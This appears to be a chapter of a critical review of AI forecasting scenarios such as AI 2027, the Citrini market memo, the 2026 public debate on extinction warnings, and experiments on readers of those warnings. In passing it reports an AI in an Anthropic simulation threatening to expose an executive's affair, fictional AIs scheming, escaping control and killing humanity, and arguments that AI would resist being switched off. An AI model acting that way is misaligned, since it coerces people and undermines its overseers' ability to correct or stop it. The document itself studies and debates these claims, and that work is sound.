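| Doublings | Time horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 months | 18.4 months |
| 10 | About six weeks of work | 45 months | 29.3 months |
| 20 | About 130 years of work | 90 months | 39.5 months |
| Without limit | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

With the accelerating curve, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had joked that the model would turn "a sloth with an abacus" into general AI within a few years. Even if the AIs of 2025 could manage only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, on this curve they would pass every possible threshold before 2029.

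The AI Futures Project admitted that it had built this trend in "a quick-and-dirty way". It replied that the curve was meant to apply only to present-day AIs, for which it remained a real possibility, and that its forecasters had relied more on their other model. There, they estimated when AIs would master a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for the gaps between passing tests and doing a real job.

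Titotal thought the second model was worse. The team had fitted a curve to the test scores, but the simulation instead used the forecasters' own estimates of the date, which differed considerably from the curve. Titotal at first accused the forecasters of leaving these estimates out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised. He also checked the first model against the past. It implied that help from AI had made AI research about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had put the gain at between 3% and 30%.

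Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland had already revised the models to allow for uncertainty in the 10% figure, among other changes. The revisions made his median for a superhuman coder about two years later, 2030 in the version he preferred. He first wrote that the critique would not significantly change the team's overall median, and later that it might.

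The critique weakens the case for the date much more than the claim that rapid progress is possible. Titotal drew six curves that were defensible from the same data, though he endorsed none of them. Superhuman coders arrive in less than a year on one extreme and never on the other, but within ten years on most of the curves. The model was therefore little help in judging whether 2027 was more likely than 2032, though the critique did less to undermine it as a reason to take the next decade seriously.

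### Borrowed rigour

Titotal objected to attaching rough models to science fiction, because readers would take the combination for rigorous research and make decisions about their lives based on it. He had no objection to either on its own. A good example was a graph on the website that showed the time horizon rising steeply towards a superhuman coder in early 2027. Members of the team shared versions of it as new AIs came out, but neither model had produced the curve. Lifland explained that it was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast, and after checking it against the simulations, he agreed that it was not representative.

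Smaller numbers in the story can also look better founded than they are. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 very fast programmers. That is four copies per programmer, and the *Footnotes* on the website now give that ratio, but the PDF edition gives eight. In one note, the authors say they were "not at all confident" about how the government would finance its work with OpenBrain and chose an arrangement "for the sake of concreteness".

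These notes are candid, and the authors admit in the PDF's introduction that "much of this is guesswork". But as with Rasmussen's reactor study, more people read the confident part than the qualifications. The authors didn't have to make the story dull, but they could have kept a graph off the website until it matched the model.

Lifland asked critics which better model people should use, since they have to plan on some view of the future. This is a good answer to anyone who wants no forecasts at all, but a weaker one to titotal, who recommended plans that would work across a wide range of dates. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) gave governments advice like titotal's. They wrote that the best-known models of AI timelines generally come from single teams or individuals, and that independent researchers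 have not systematically tried to reproduce them or find errors in the code. For *AI 2027*, a physicist did much of that work in his spare time. The RAND report has some ties to the dispute, since its researchers thank Kokotajlo for feedback and AI models wrote most of its first draft.

### Shared fictions and what they set in motion

A forecast can have authority without being accurate if enough people act on it. Nobody can calculate the return on a machine that doesn't exist yet, so investors act on a story about it as if the story were true. The sociologist Jens Beckert calls this a fictional expectation. When one company builds data centres because of the story, its rivals have a reason to build them too, and officials have a reason to plan for the result. Each decision makes the story look better supported to everyone else.

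Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip makers turned it into a shared timetable, and any company that missed it fell behind its competitors. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applied this approach to the AI industry. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can show that it has failed, and funding continues. It depends on what the paper calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined technologies that people accept as fact because scientists and engineers describe them. Belsunces Gonçalves includes warnings of human extinction among these fictions, arguing that they make the technology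 seem inevitable, draw attention away from present harms, and make the companies' leaders look like guardians of humanity.

The paper concentrates on industry leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, but some of its argument also fits *AI 2027*. The scenario presents an imagined technology with charts, credentials and references to research, and its fictional arms race could encourage a real one. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public statement of the view that more computing power and AI-assisted research will soon lead to general AI, a view they think drives both investment and security fears.

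Other parts of Belsunces Gonçalves's argument fit *AI 2027* badly. *AI 2027* attaches dates to its promises, rather than leaving them in an undefined future, and invites bets. Its leading company is openly invented. The authors deny any wish to hype AI, hope that their story won't come true, and depict both a race that kills everyone and a slowdown that saves humanity. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that fears of extinction reinforce calls for unregulated progress, but this team has asked for nearly the opposite.

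Marcus accepted that the authors wanted to slow the AI race, but argued that AI 2027 was speeding it up. In his view, stories about imminent superintelligence are free advertising for companies that need to raise enormous sums, and a plot about Chinese theft helps hawks in both the United States and China.

This could be true, but neither critic traced any money or policy to the scenario. The OpenAI funding round that Belsunces Gonçalves cites, worth up to $40 billion, can't be an effect of it, because OpenAI announced the deal a few days before *AI 2027* came out. Technology companies also had their own reasons to spend. Sarma and colleagues note that a firm may invest simply to keep a competitor from getting there first. Historians could link Le Queux's stories to the founding of MI5 because they knew which official had passed on his readers' reports and which committee had received them.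 Anyone who thinks *AI 2027* accelerated the race needs similar evidence, such as an investor or official who changed a decision after reading it.

The theory also risks explaining too much. Belsunces Gonçalves counts promises of abundance, warnings of extinction, and both near and distant dates as deep hype, so it is hard to think of a serious statement about general AI that would count against the argument. The paper also treats general AI as technically unfeasible, which is the point in dispute. If the technology is coming, some of the investment is a response to evidence.

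### A story as illustration, and a story as advice

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its middle part tells how a fictional AI called Sable escapes its company's control and wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky had warned futurists in 2007 that adding details to a prediction makes it less likely to come true, and he and Soares offer Sable only as an illustration. They argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the path, just as someone watching a beginner play the best chess program can't predict the moves but can be confident that the program will win.

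This protects their claim from the conjunction rule, because they don't need Sable's particular route to be likely. But the claim then depends entirely on their arguments that a superhuman AI would have goals of its own, that these would conflict with human survival, and that people could not stop it. The chess comparison supports only the last of these, because it assumes that the two sides are opponents. Their forecast is also harder to score than *AI 2027*, because they don't say when anyone will build such an AI. And calling a story an illustration may not limit its influence, since labeling a story as fiction had little effect in most of the experiments.

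*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, uses a story for another purpose, to recommend a ten-year delay. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AIs improve themselves faster than people can follow, and each country can verify that the other is complying. The two countries use the decade to work out how to make AI safe, and they keep the whole process reversible.

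The plan spreads power widely, which fixes a fault in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, where humanity survives but a small committee controls the most powerful AI. Rodriguez and Cox call that outcome an irreversible concentration of power, and its authors had said from the start that they were not recommending it. But they were never neutral about policy. They insisted that the scenario was not an exhortation, yet within weeks of publishing it they wrote that they might work on policy recommendations, the outlines of which would not surprise anyone who had heard their interviews.

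Readers who found the politics of *AI 2027* convincing have a reason to doubt *AI 2040*, because in the earlier story China offers the United States a pause and the president refuses. Still, someone can reasonably forecast one future and campaign for another.

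## 2026: a fictional market memo and a mass audience for stories of AI catastrophe

Critics of *AI 2027* named no investor who had acted on it. Less than a year after it came out, another scenario seemed to move the American stock market. Citrini Research posted its memo online on Sunday 22 February 2026, and share prices fell the next day. In September, a far larger audience heard from people who had helped build AI that it might kill everyone, and newspaper columnists began to ask how that could happen.

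### From layoffs to bad loans

Citrini Research had some standing with investors. James van Geelen founded the firm in 2023, and Lichtenberg reports that it became the top finance publication on the newsletter site Substack after spotting early investments in AI and weight-loss drugs. The memo itself, titled *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), starts with software. ServiceNow, a real company, charges its clients for each employee who uses its product. In the story, clients use AI to cut 15% of their staff and cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then lays off 15% of its own staff and spends the savings on AI.

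The damage spreads because office workers buy so much. Citrini estimates that they hold half of American jobs and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, and assumes that a 2% fall in their employment cuts that spending by 3% to 4%. One character in the memo loses a $180,000 job as a product manager and ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver.

Then the losses reach lenders. Investment funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan in September 2027. Much of the funds' money comes from life insurers, whose regulators now demand more capital. Shares crash that November. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 is down 38%, and investors doubt that the country's $13 trillion of mortgages will be repaid, because borrowers who were creditworthy when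 they took out their loans have lost their salaries.

Citrini calls this a feedback loop "with no natural brake". Whether such a loop runs away depends on how much it shrinks at each turn. Suppose that every dollar of lost wages leads, through lower spending and further layoffs, to another *g* dollars of lost wages. If *g* is less than 1, the total loss is:

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

If *g* is 0.5, the first dollar of loss grows to two dollars before the process dies out, and if *g* is 0.8, it grows to five. The loss has no limit only if *g* stays at 1 or above. Citrini's story depends on a high *g*, but the memo contains no estimate of it.

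### What moved prices on 23 February

The S&P 500 fell 1% that Monday, to 6,837.75, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7%. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) put President Trump's new tariffs first among the causes and fears about AI second. Trump had just raised a global tariff from 10% to 15%, according to Briefing.com's *AI-disruption fears send major averages lower* (2026). Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* also cited growing tension between the United States and Iran, and new coding tools from the AI company Anthropic. Linas's commentary on the memo, *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, gives the figure for the investment firm KKR.

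| Company | Fall | Link with the memo | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | Citrini does not mention it. | Anthropic's new coding tools |
| KKR | 9% | Citrini names it among the lenders in trouble. | Tariffs, Iran and earlier worries about software |
| American Express | 7.2% | Citrini says it suffers most of the card companies. | Tariffs and Iran |

The fall in American Express shares is the best evidence that the memo had an effect. In the story, the company loses well-paid customers to layoffs and fees to AI shopping agents that use cheaper payment methods. Trading Economics linked the fall to research on job losses from AI, which probably means the memo. But Citrini names dozens of companies, and anyone who looks afterwards for the ones that fell will find some on any bad day for the market. A fair test would compare all the companies it names with similar ones it leaves out.

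Investors were already worried about AI before the memo. The S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February, a bigger drop than the one on the 23rd, as investors sold the likely losers from AI (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). Five days later Flight (2026), in *Infl-AI-tion Risks*, told clients of the trading firm Citadel Securities that such fears were dominating markets.

The timing of the fall leaves it unclear whether the memo caused it. Sosnick wrote at midday in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (2026) that the S&P 500 had opened roughly flat and briefly risen before it fell. The memo had been public since Sunday, so if it caused the fall, the market might have dropped immediately. But traders may have needed a few hours to notice how many other people were reading it.

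The memo therefore probably caused much of the fall in a few financial shares, and an unknown part of the 1% fall in the index. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was suitably careful to suggest only that a story the firm itself had published might be one cause.

Even if the memo caused the whole fall, investors did not behave as though they believed it. A 38% drop from the memo's fictional peak of nearly 8,000 would leave the S&P 500 at about 4,960, or 28% below its level before the memo. If nothing else changed, a 1% fall in price would mean that investors had raised the probability they gave that outcome by less than four percentage points. Some sellers may not have believed the story at all, and sold only because they expected others to.

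Krugman compared the episode with the 1938 *War of the Worlds* broadcast, and the comparison fits the audiences better than the texts. He argued that Americans in 1938 were ready to panic after the Depression had worsened again and as war approached in Europe. Investors in 2026 had just seen the Supreme Court strike down most of Trump's tariffs and Trump impose new ones, and they feared an attack on Iran. But the frightened listeners in 1938 had mistaken a play for news, while Citrini's readers knew the memo from 2028 was fiction and were reacting to its argument. The comparison also relies on an old account of mass panic that historians now mostly reject.

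A scary story could in principle cause the slump it describes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, feared that investors might cause a downturn by reacting to what they read on their phones. The article reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that a 10% fall in share prices, lasting through the second quarter, would reduce American growth by 0.5 percentage points. If the effect is proportional, a 1% fall lasting as long would reduce growth by 0.05 points, which is too little to start a recession.

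Michael Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* replied to the memo by keeping its premise, its format and much of its preface, but giving it a happy ending. *The Times* had replied to Chesney in the same way in 1871. It objected then that an author can choose how an imaginary history ends, and that objection still applies.

### Citadel Securities replies with evidence

Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which Frank Flight wrote within two days of the memo, is a better kind of answer because a reader can check it. Flight began with jobs data: unemployment was 4.28%, and advertised vacancies for software engineers were 11% higher than a year before. These figures show that the crisis had not started, but they do not contradict Citrini, which ends its memo by placing the reader in February 2026 and accepting that the loops "have not begun". In the memo's story,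 software vacancies collapse in the last two months of 2026.

Flight next addressed how quickly AI would spread. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining uses become less profitable. Self-improving AI does not make companies reorganise any faster, and surveys showed that the share of adults using AI for work every day was fairly stable. This is good evidence against a collapse within two years, but weaker evidence against a later one, because the early part of an S-curve looks flat whether the steep part is near or far.

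He also thought the cost of computing would slow the replacement of office workers. Replacing them would take vastly more computing power, so its price would rise, and companies would stop once a machine cost more than a person. The mechanism is sound, but at Citrini's invented prices it would take effect very late. In the memo, an AI does the work of the $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, so the price could rise 75-fold before the manager became cheaper.

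Flight's best argument was about demand. Total output equals total spending by definition, because somebody buys, invests in or stores whatever the economy produces. Citrini, however, describes "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. If output rises from 100 to 105 while household spending falls from 70 to 65, investment, government spending and net exports must together rise from 30 to 40. The *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong added that companies would have little reason to invest so much if they expected nobody to buy the results.

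This rules out a lasting boom that nobody pays for, but not an ordinary slump in which output and spending fall together, and Citrini's economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. Krugman's objection to such a slump is that lower prices leave other people with more to spend, so disruption in one part of the economy need not reduce total spending. He made one exception, for a world in which the losers from AI carry so much debt that they must cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs, though he saw no evidence for it. The second half of the memo describes such a world, but its totals for mortgages and private loans show only how much people owe, not how sharply they would cut their spending.

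Flight conceded that wages could collapse as a share of income if companies could replace nearly all workers at a steady cost. Even then, he argued, owners would spend or invest some of their profits, and democratic governments would tax and redistribute some of the rest. In Citrini's story, the government debates such payments but moves too slowly. Flight's data can't show which of them is right about how politicians would respond.

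His historical examples are the weakest part. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would bring a fifteen-hour working week, but people chose to consume more instead. Microsoft Office helped office workers rather than replacing them. Neither example addresses Citrini's claim that AI, unlike a word processor, could also do the new jobs it creates.

The best reply to Flight came from the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, who wrote to Armstrong about the Engels' pause. This is the economist Robert Allen's name for a period in late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century Britain when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Lichtenberg notes that the Bank of America Institute saw something similar in February 2026, with profits rising relative to wages. The precedent shows that workers can wait decades for their share of a new technology's benefits,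 a delay that Flight's account of rising real incomes leaves out.

But output kept growing during the Engels' pause, so the precedent supports a future of poor wages much better than one of mass unemployment and a crash. In the memo, labour's share of American output falls from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024, and then to 46% in four years, about sixteen times the historical rate.

### How the memo's dates have fared

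Most of Citrini's disaster lies in 2027 and 2028, but the memo includes several figures that readers can check on the way.

| Date in the story | Claim | Starting point in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | The S&P 500 peaks near 8,000. | 6,838 |
| October 2026 | Job openings fall below 5.5 million, 15% fewer than a year earlier. | Software vacancies were rising. |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000. | Citrini reports no crisis. |
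| June 2028 | Unemployment reaches 10.2%. | 4.28% |

Share prices had not collapsed by the autumn of 2026. In November, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that a Dow of one million would be twenty times its current value. That puts the Dow at roughly 50,000, close to the 49,625 it had reached before the memo appeared. This suggests a weaker boom than the one in Citrini's story, in which the S&P 500 gains about 16% by October, although the Dow follows only thirty companies and the S&P 500 may have done better. It does not count against the story's crash, which Citrini dates to November 2027.

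Unemployment is a poor early test because both sides expected it to stay low in 2026. Citrini's narrator says that the headline rate had still not jumped at the end of that year. Job openings are a better test, since Flight's indicators pointed to a stronger labour market, while openings fall by 15% in Citrini's story. Flight's data stop in February, so they can serve only as a baseline. Nobody can check the forecast of 10.2% unemployment before the middle of 2028.

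### September 2026: the general public hears about extinction

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced the post with a count of 169 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on giving AI the right goals, supported Coxon and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable". Within days the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had called for slower development.

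Many people thought AI companies had something to gain from these stories. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, suggested that frightened governments would write rules that rich companies could afford to follow and new competitors could not. Others thought that saying AI could kill everyone would help sell it by making it sound clever.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that these theories were plainly false. The blogger, a co-author of *AI 2027*, pointed out that several company leaders had issued the same warnings before they had companies. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. The survey is strong evidence that people without shares in an AI company sincerely hold this belief, but much weaker evidence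 that it is true, because experts in building AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects on the world.

In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argued that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing harms that AI already does. Her argument also doesn't depend on whether the executives are sincere. She was suspicious partly because the warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing, but Coxon's resignation explains the timing at least as well. To show that worry about extinction displaces worry about existing harms, she would need to measure what people and newspapers pay attention to.

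Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blamed the industry's framing of the debate. He said technology companies had drawn on a long history of stories about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of men too brilliant for outsiders to question. He was dismayed that so few journalists had looked into where the claims came from. That complaint is fair for the 10% figure, which Hubinger offered as a personal view and broadcasters repeated as news. Ball's larger claim, that the industry imposed the story, fits less well with his own examples, because he traced the warnings to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

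In the summary line of *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepts that AI's dangers are real and adds that "doomerism may be counterproductive". He was declining Alexander's challenge to a public debate for money. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker had argued that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with motivation, since a system can be very good at solving problems without wanting to rule anyone.

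Researchers who think the danger is real dispute this. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI far beyond human ability will very likely pursue goals, that the goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that such a system would be lethal. They say it would seek money, energy and protection from being switched off even if it did not enjoy power, because these are useful for almost any goal. As evidence that AI will not stop at the human level, they cite the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. The example shows how fast a machine can overtake people when the rules define winning exactly, but it does not show what goals a more general system would have, which is what they and Pinker disagree about.

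Tone may matter as well as argument. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complained that Hubinger mentioned extinction as if it were a fun fact. In November, after the AI Futures Project updated its timelines, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris estimated perhaps a 20% chance that problems with AI's goals would disrupt ordinary life within a year. Wennerberg thought dry qualifications had obscured the point. These estimates are also easy to confuse. Hubinger's 10% over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1% a year. Shlegeris's figure is twenty times as high, but it covers major wars and released bioweapons as well as human extinction.

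### "How, exactly?"

In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, published in the *Chicago Sun-Times*, Neil Steinberg put the title's question to Google's chatbot Gemini and printed the answers. They described four kinds of danger: an AI with the wrong goal, an AI that people can't switch off, people who use AI to design a plague, and a society that depends on machines nobody understands. Gemini's reply that an AI might neutralise whatever stood in its way did not satisfy Steinberg, who asked again how.

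Steinberg also admitted to doom fatigue. He had lived through predictions of nuclear war, famine and overpopulation, "yet here we are". That record is a good reason to discount the next prediction of famine, but it is weaker evidence against extinction, because a correct prediction of extinction would leave no survivors to look back on it. He added that cars kill 1.16 million people a year, far more than the two atomic bombs did. But even a one-in-5,000 annual chance of killing all eight billion people would average 1.6 million deaths a year.

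Archer (2026), in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, distinguished the end of civilisation from the death of every human being. A plague or a failed power grid might end civilisation, but killing everyone would require something that reaches people on remote islands and in bunkers.

In *AI 2027*, the AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines. Pinker quoted this passage at the start of his November essay and responded in the heading, "Really? Really?" Yet the story includes the drones because someone was bound to ask how people in submarines would die. Without such details, a warning that AI might kill everyone sounds unsupported, but adding them makes it sound like a novel and, by the conjunction rule, makes the scenario less probable.

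Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by some means. Suppose that in 40% of those cases it uses biological weapons, in 10% of those it triggers them with a spray, and in half of those it needs drones. The full story then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.2%. A reader can find the spray ridiculous and still accept the assumed 10%.

It is still reasonable to ask how AI could cause extinction, because if nobody could describe a workable route, that would be a good reason to doubt the danger. One feasible route is enough to answer that doubt, even if it is unlikely. But a single route, however well told, can't show that extinction is probable. An argument for that has to cover many routes at once, as Yudkowsky and Soares tried to do with their comparison to chess.

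Pinker's older argument about motivation is a much more serious challenge than his ridicule of one ending. If advanced AI never acquires goals that conflict with human survival, it has no reason of its own to take any of the routes. People could still use it to kill, as in Gemini's third answer.

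## 2025 to 2026: experiments on readers of warnings about AI

Marcus thought *AI 2027* persuaded people mainly through storytelling, and Lennard thought talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI already causes. Experiments can test both of these claims about readers. Since 2024, several teams have given people warnings about AI or other distant risks and measured the effects.

### What three alarming articles changed

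Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, paid 900 Americans to answer questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. They kept the 815 who passed a comprehension test and had no training in computer science. They had randomly assigned 97 of these people to read a "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper report of Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its AI, Claude, threatened to expose an executive's affair. The other 718 read neutral explanations of chatbots or systems that recommend films and products.

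The table gives the average change among the 97 Doomsday readers. A Bayes factor of 10 for a change means the answers are ten times as likely if the reading had an effect as if it had none. Hou and colleagues treat any factor below 3, for or against a change, as inconclusive.

| Question | Change | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI good for society? (five-point scale) | −0.40 | 147,324 for a change |
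| Can testing make AI safe? (five-point scale) | −0.32 | 36.87 for a change |
| Will AI replace human experts? | +9 percentage points | 2.60 for a change |
| Would you prefer an AI doctor? | −6 points | 1.25 against |
| Would you prefer AI teachers for children? | −4 points | 1.41 against |
| Could humans lose control of AI? (five-point scale) | −0.14 | 1.47 against |
| Will AI teach as well as human teachers? | +4 points | 1.80 against |
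| Can AI replace human company? | −3 points | 1.94 against |
| How responsible is the AI for harm? (rank, 1 is most) | −0.07 | 2.21 against |
| Will AI treat patients as well as doctors? | −4 points | 2.25 against |
| How responsible is the developer? (rank) | +0.05 | 3.27 against |
| How responsible is the user? (rank) | +0.02 | 4.83 against |
| Average of the six questions on replacing people | 0.00 | 7.01 against |

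The articles clearly lowered people's opinion of AI's effect on society, though by less than half a step on the scale. They also lowered confidence in safety testing but had no detectable effect on most of the other answers.

Compared with readers of the neutral packets, readers of the Doomsday articles about dangerous AI ended up more worried about losing control of it, although scores on this measure fell in every group. They fell by 0.14 points among Doomsday readers and by between 0.29 and 0.75 among readers of the neutral packets. The likely reason for the fall is that Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading. The first set included whether AI can influence people's opinions, which is easy to accept, while the second included whether people might become unable to turn AI off, which is a much stronger claim. Hou and colleagues did not test the difference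 between Doomsday readers and the other groups, which ranges from 0.15 to 0.61 points depending on the neutral packet.

The same comparison strengthens the two clear results. Readers of the neutral packets came to think slightly better of AI and of safety testing, which widened the gap between them and the Doomsday readers to about half a point on each question.

The experiment mainly tested the effect of describing AI in human-like terms. Critics have long complained that writing about AI as though it thinks and decides misleads the public. Half of the neutral packets used such language, saying for example that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half referred to "the mechanisms behind them". With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on twelve of the thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the other.

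This is reassuring about single phrases in an explanatory article. It is little evidence about a story like *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 is a character who schemes for months, because the human-like language can't be removed without removing the plot. The experiment also can't show whether alarming stories persuade better than alarming analysis, since the Doomsday packet mixed argument, journalism and a dramatic test result.

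### Experts and newcomers

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared different kinds of warning directly. Field emailed 1,090 people who worked on AI or had published research on it, and 111 replied. The survey software gave each of them one of four readings at random:

- an explanation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell of why advanced AI might be hard to control;
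- Bill Joy's essay of 2000;
- part of "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose as a vivid scenario set in the near future;
- a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as the comparison.

Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance, and no text clearly changed answers more than the others. They found Russell's text the most convincing. One expert dismissed an assigned text with the words "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

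Experts may hold firm and coherent worldviews, as Field inferred from the small shifts, but the survey was too small to show it. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, a study will usually detect a difference only if it is around 0.8 standard deviations or more, nearly three times the average effect of a fear appeal in Tannenbaum's review. Aschenbrenner's scenario could have been considerably more persuasive than Russell's argument without Field detecting it.

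Field also suggested that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. Only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, the term for Bensinger and colleagues' point that money and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any goal. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who are already worried have more reason to read about it.

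A study at Harvard University found larger shifts among people who were new to the subject. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, for 35 minutes and questions from the audience for 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimate, 6 lowering it and 54 giving the same answer.

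| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

In the expert row, only two people changed their minds. The rest of the pattern is more convincing, and it makes sense that an argument has most effect on people who haven't heard it. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds may have been more willing to admit they had known little.

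The study also had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of sitting in a sympathetic room and answering the same question twice. The participants had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their average estimate at the start was three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the real change was smaller. And Soares was measuring the success of his own talk, although the anonymous answers and Kestin's objections reduce that problem a little.

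The audience also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour spent mostly listening to one advocate. The increase was largest among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject.

### Writing oneself into the disaster

Chesney set his last battle at a suburban railway station, near the homes of the readers he wanted to alarm. Software can now set a disaster in each reader's own life. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks about a person's life, writes the opening of a disaster story set in it, and suggests the next few words whenever the person stops typing. Their first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to American science funding, and their second, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites, so neither was about AI catastrophe.

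In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of roughly equal size. The first group wrote with the machine for six or seven minutes, the second read a story written by experts, and the third used the machine to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the first group scored than each of the others.

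| Subject | Compared with | Psychological closeness | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Reading a story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
| Satellite attack | Reading a story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite attack | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.38 means the average person who wrote about a satellite attack felt closer to the risk than about 65% of those who read about one. The effect on closeness was almost the same for both topics, but the effect on policy views was more than three times as large for satellites, so making a risk feel closer does not reliably change what people want done about it.

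Ashkinaze and colleagues think opinions about science funding were already more settled. The news had covered the subject about thirty times as much in the previous two years, and people's politics predicted their views on it better. In the first experiment, writing with the machine raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the story among people who knew little about science funding, and hardly at all among the rest. This resembles the Harvard result. If their explanation is right, stories of AI catastrophe may affect policy views less as the subject becomes more familiar, though nobody has tested that.

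Differences between the two experiments could explain part of the gap. The researchers measured support for science funding with two questions and support for satellite security with seven, which they chose partly because answers to the first two had barely changed. The comparison story in the satellite experiment was about a satellite attack, whereas the one in the first experiment was about a girl whom a new treatment had cured of cancer. The first experiment therefore compared a personal story about a loss with someone else's story about a benefit, so the second is a better test of personalisation.

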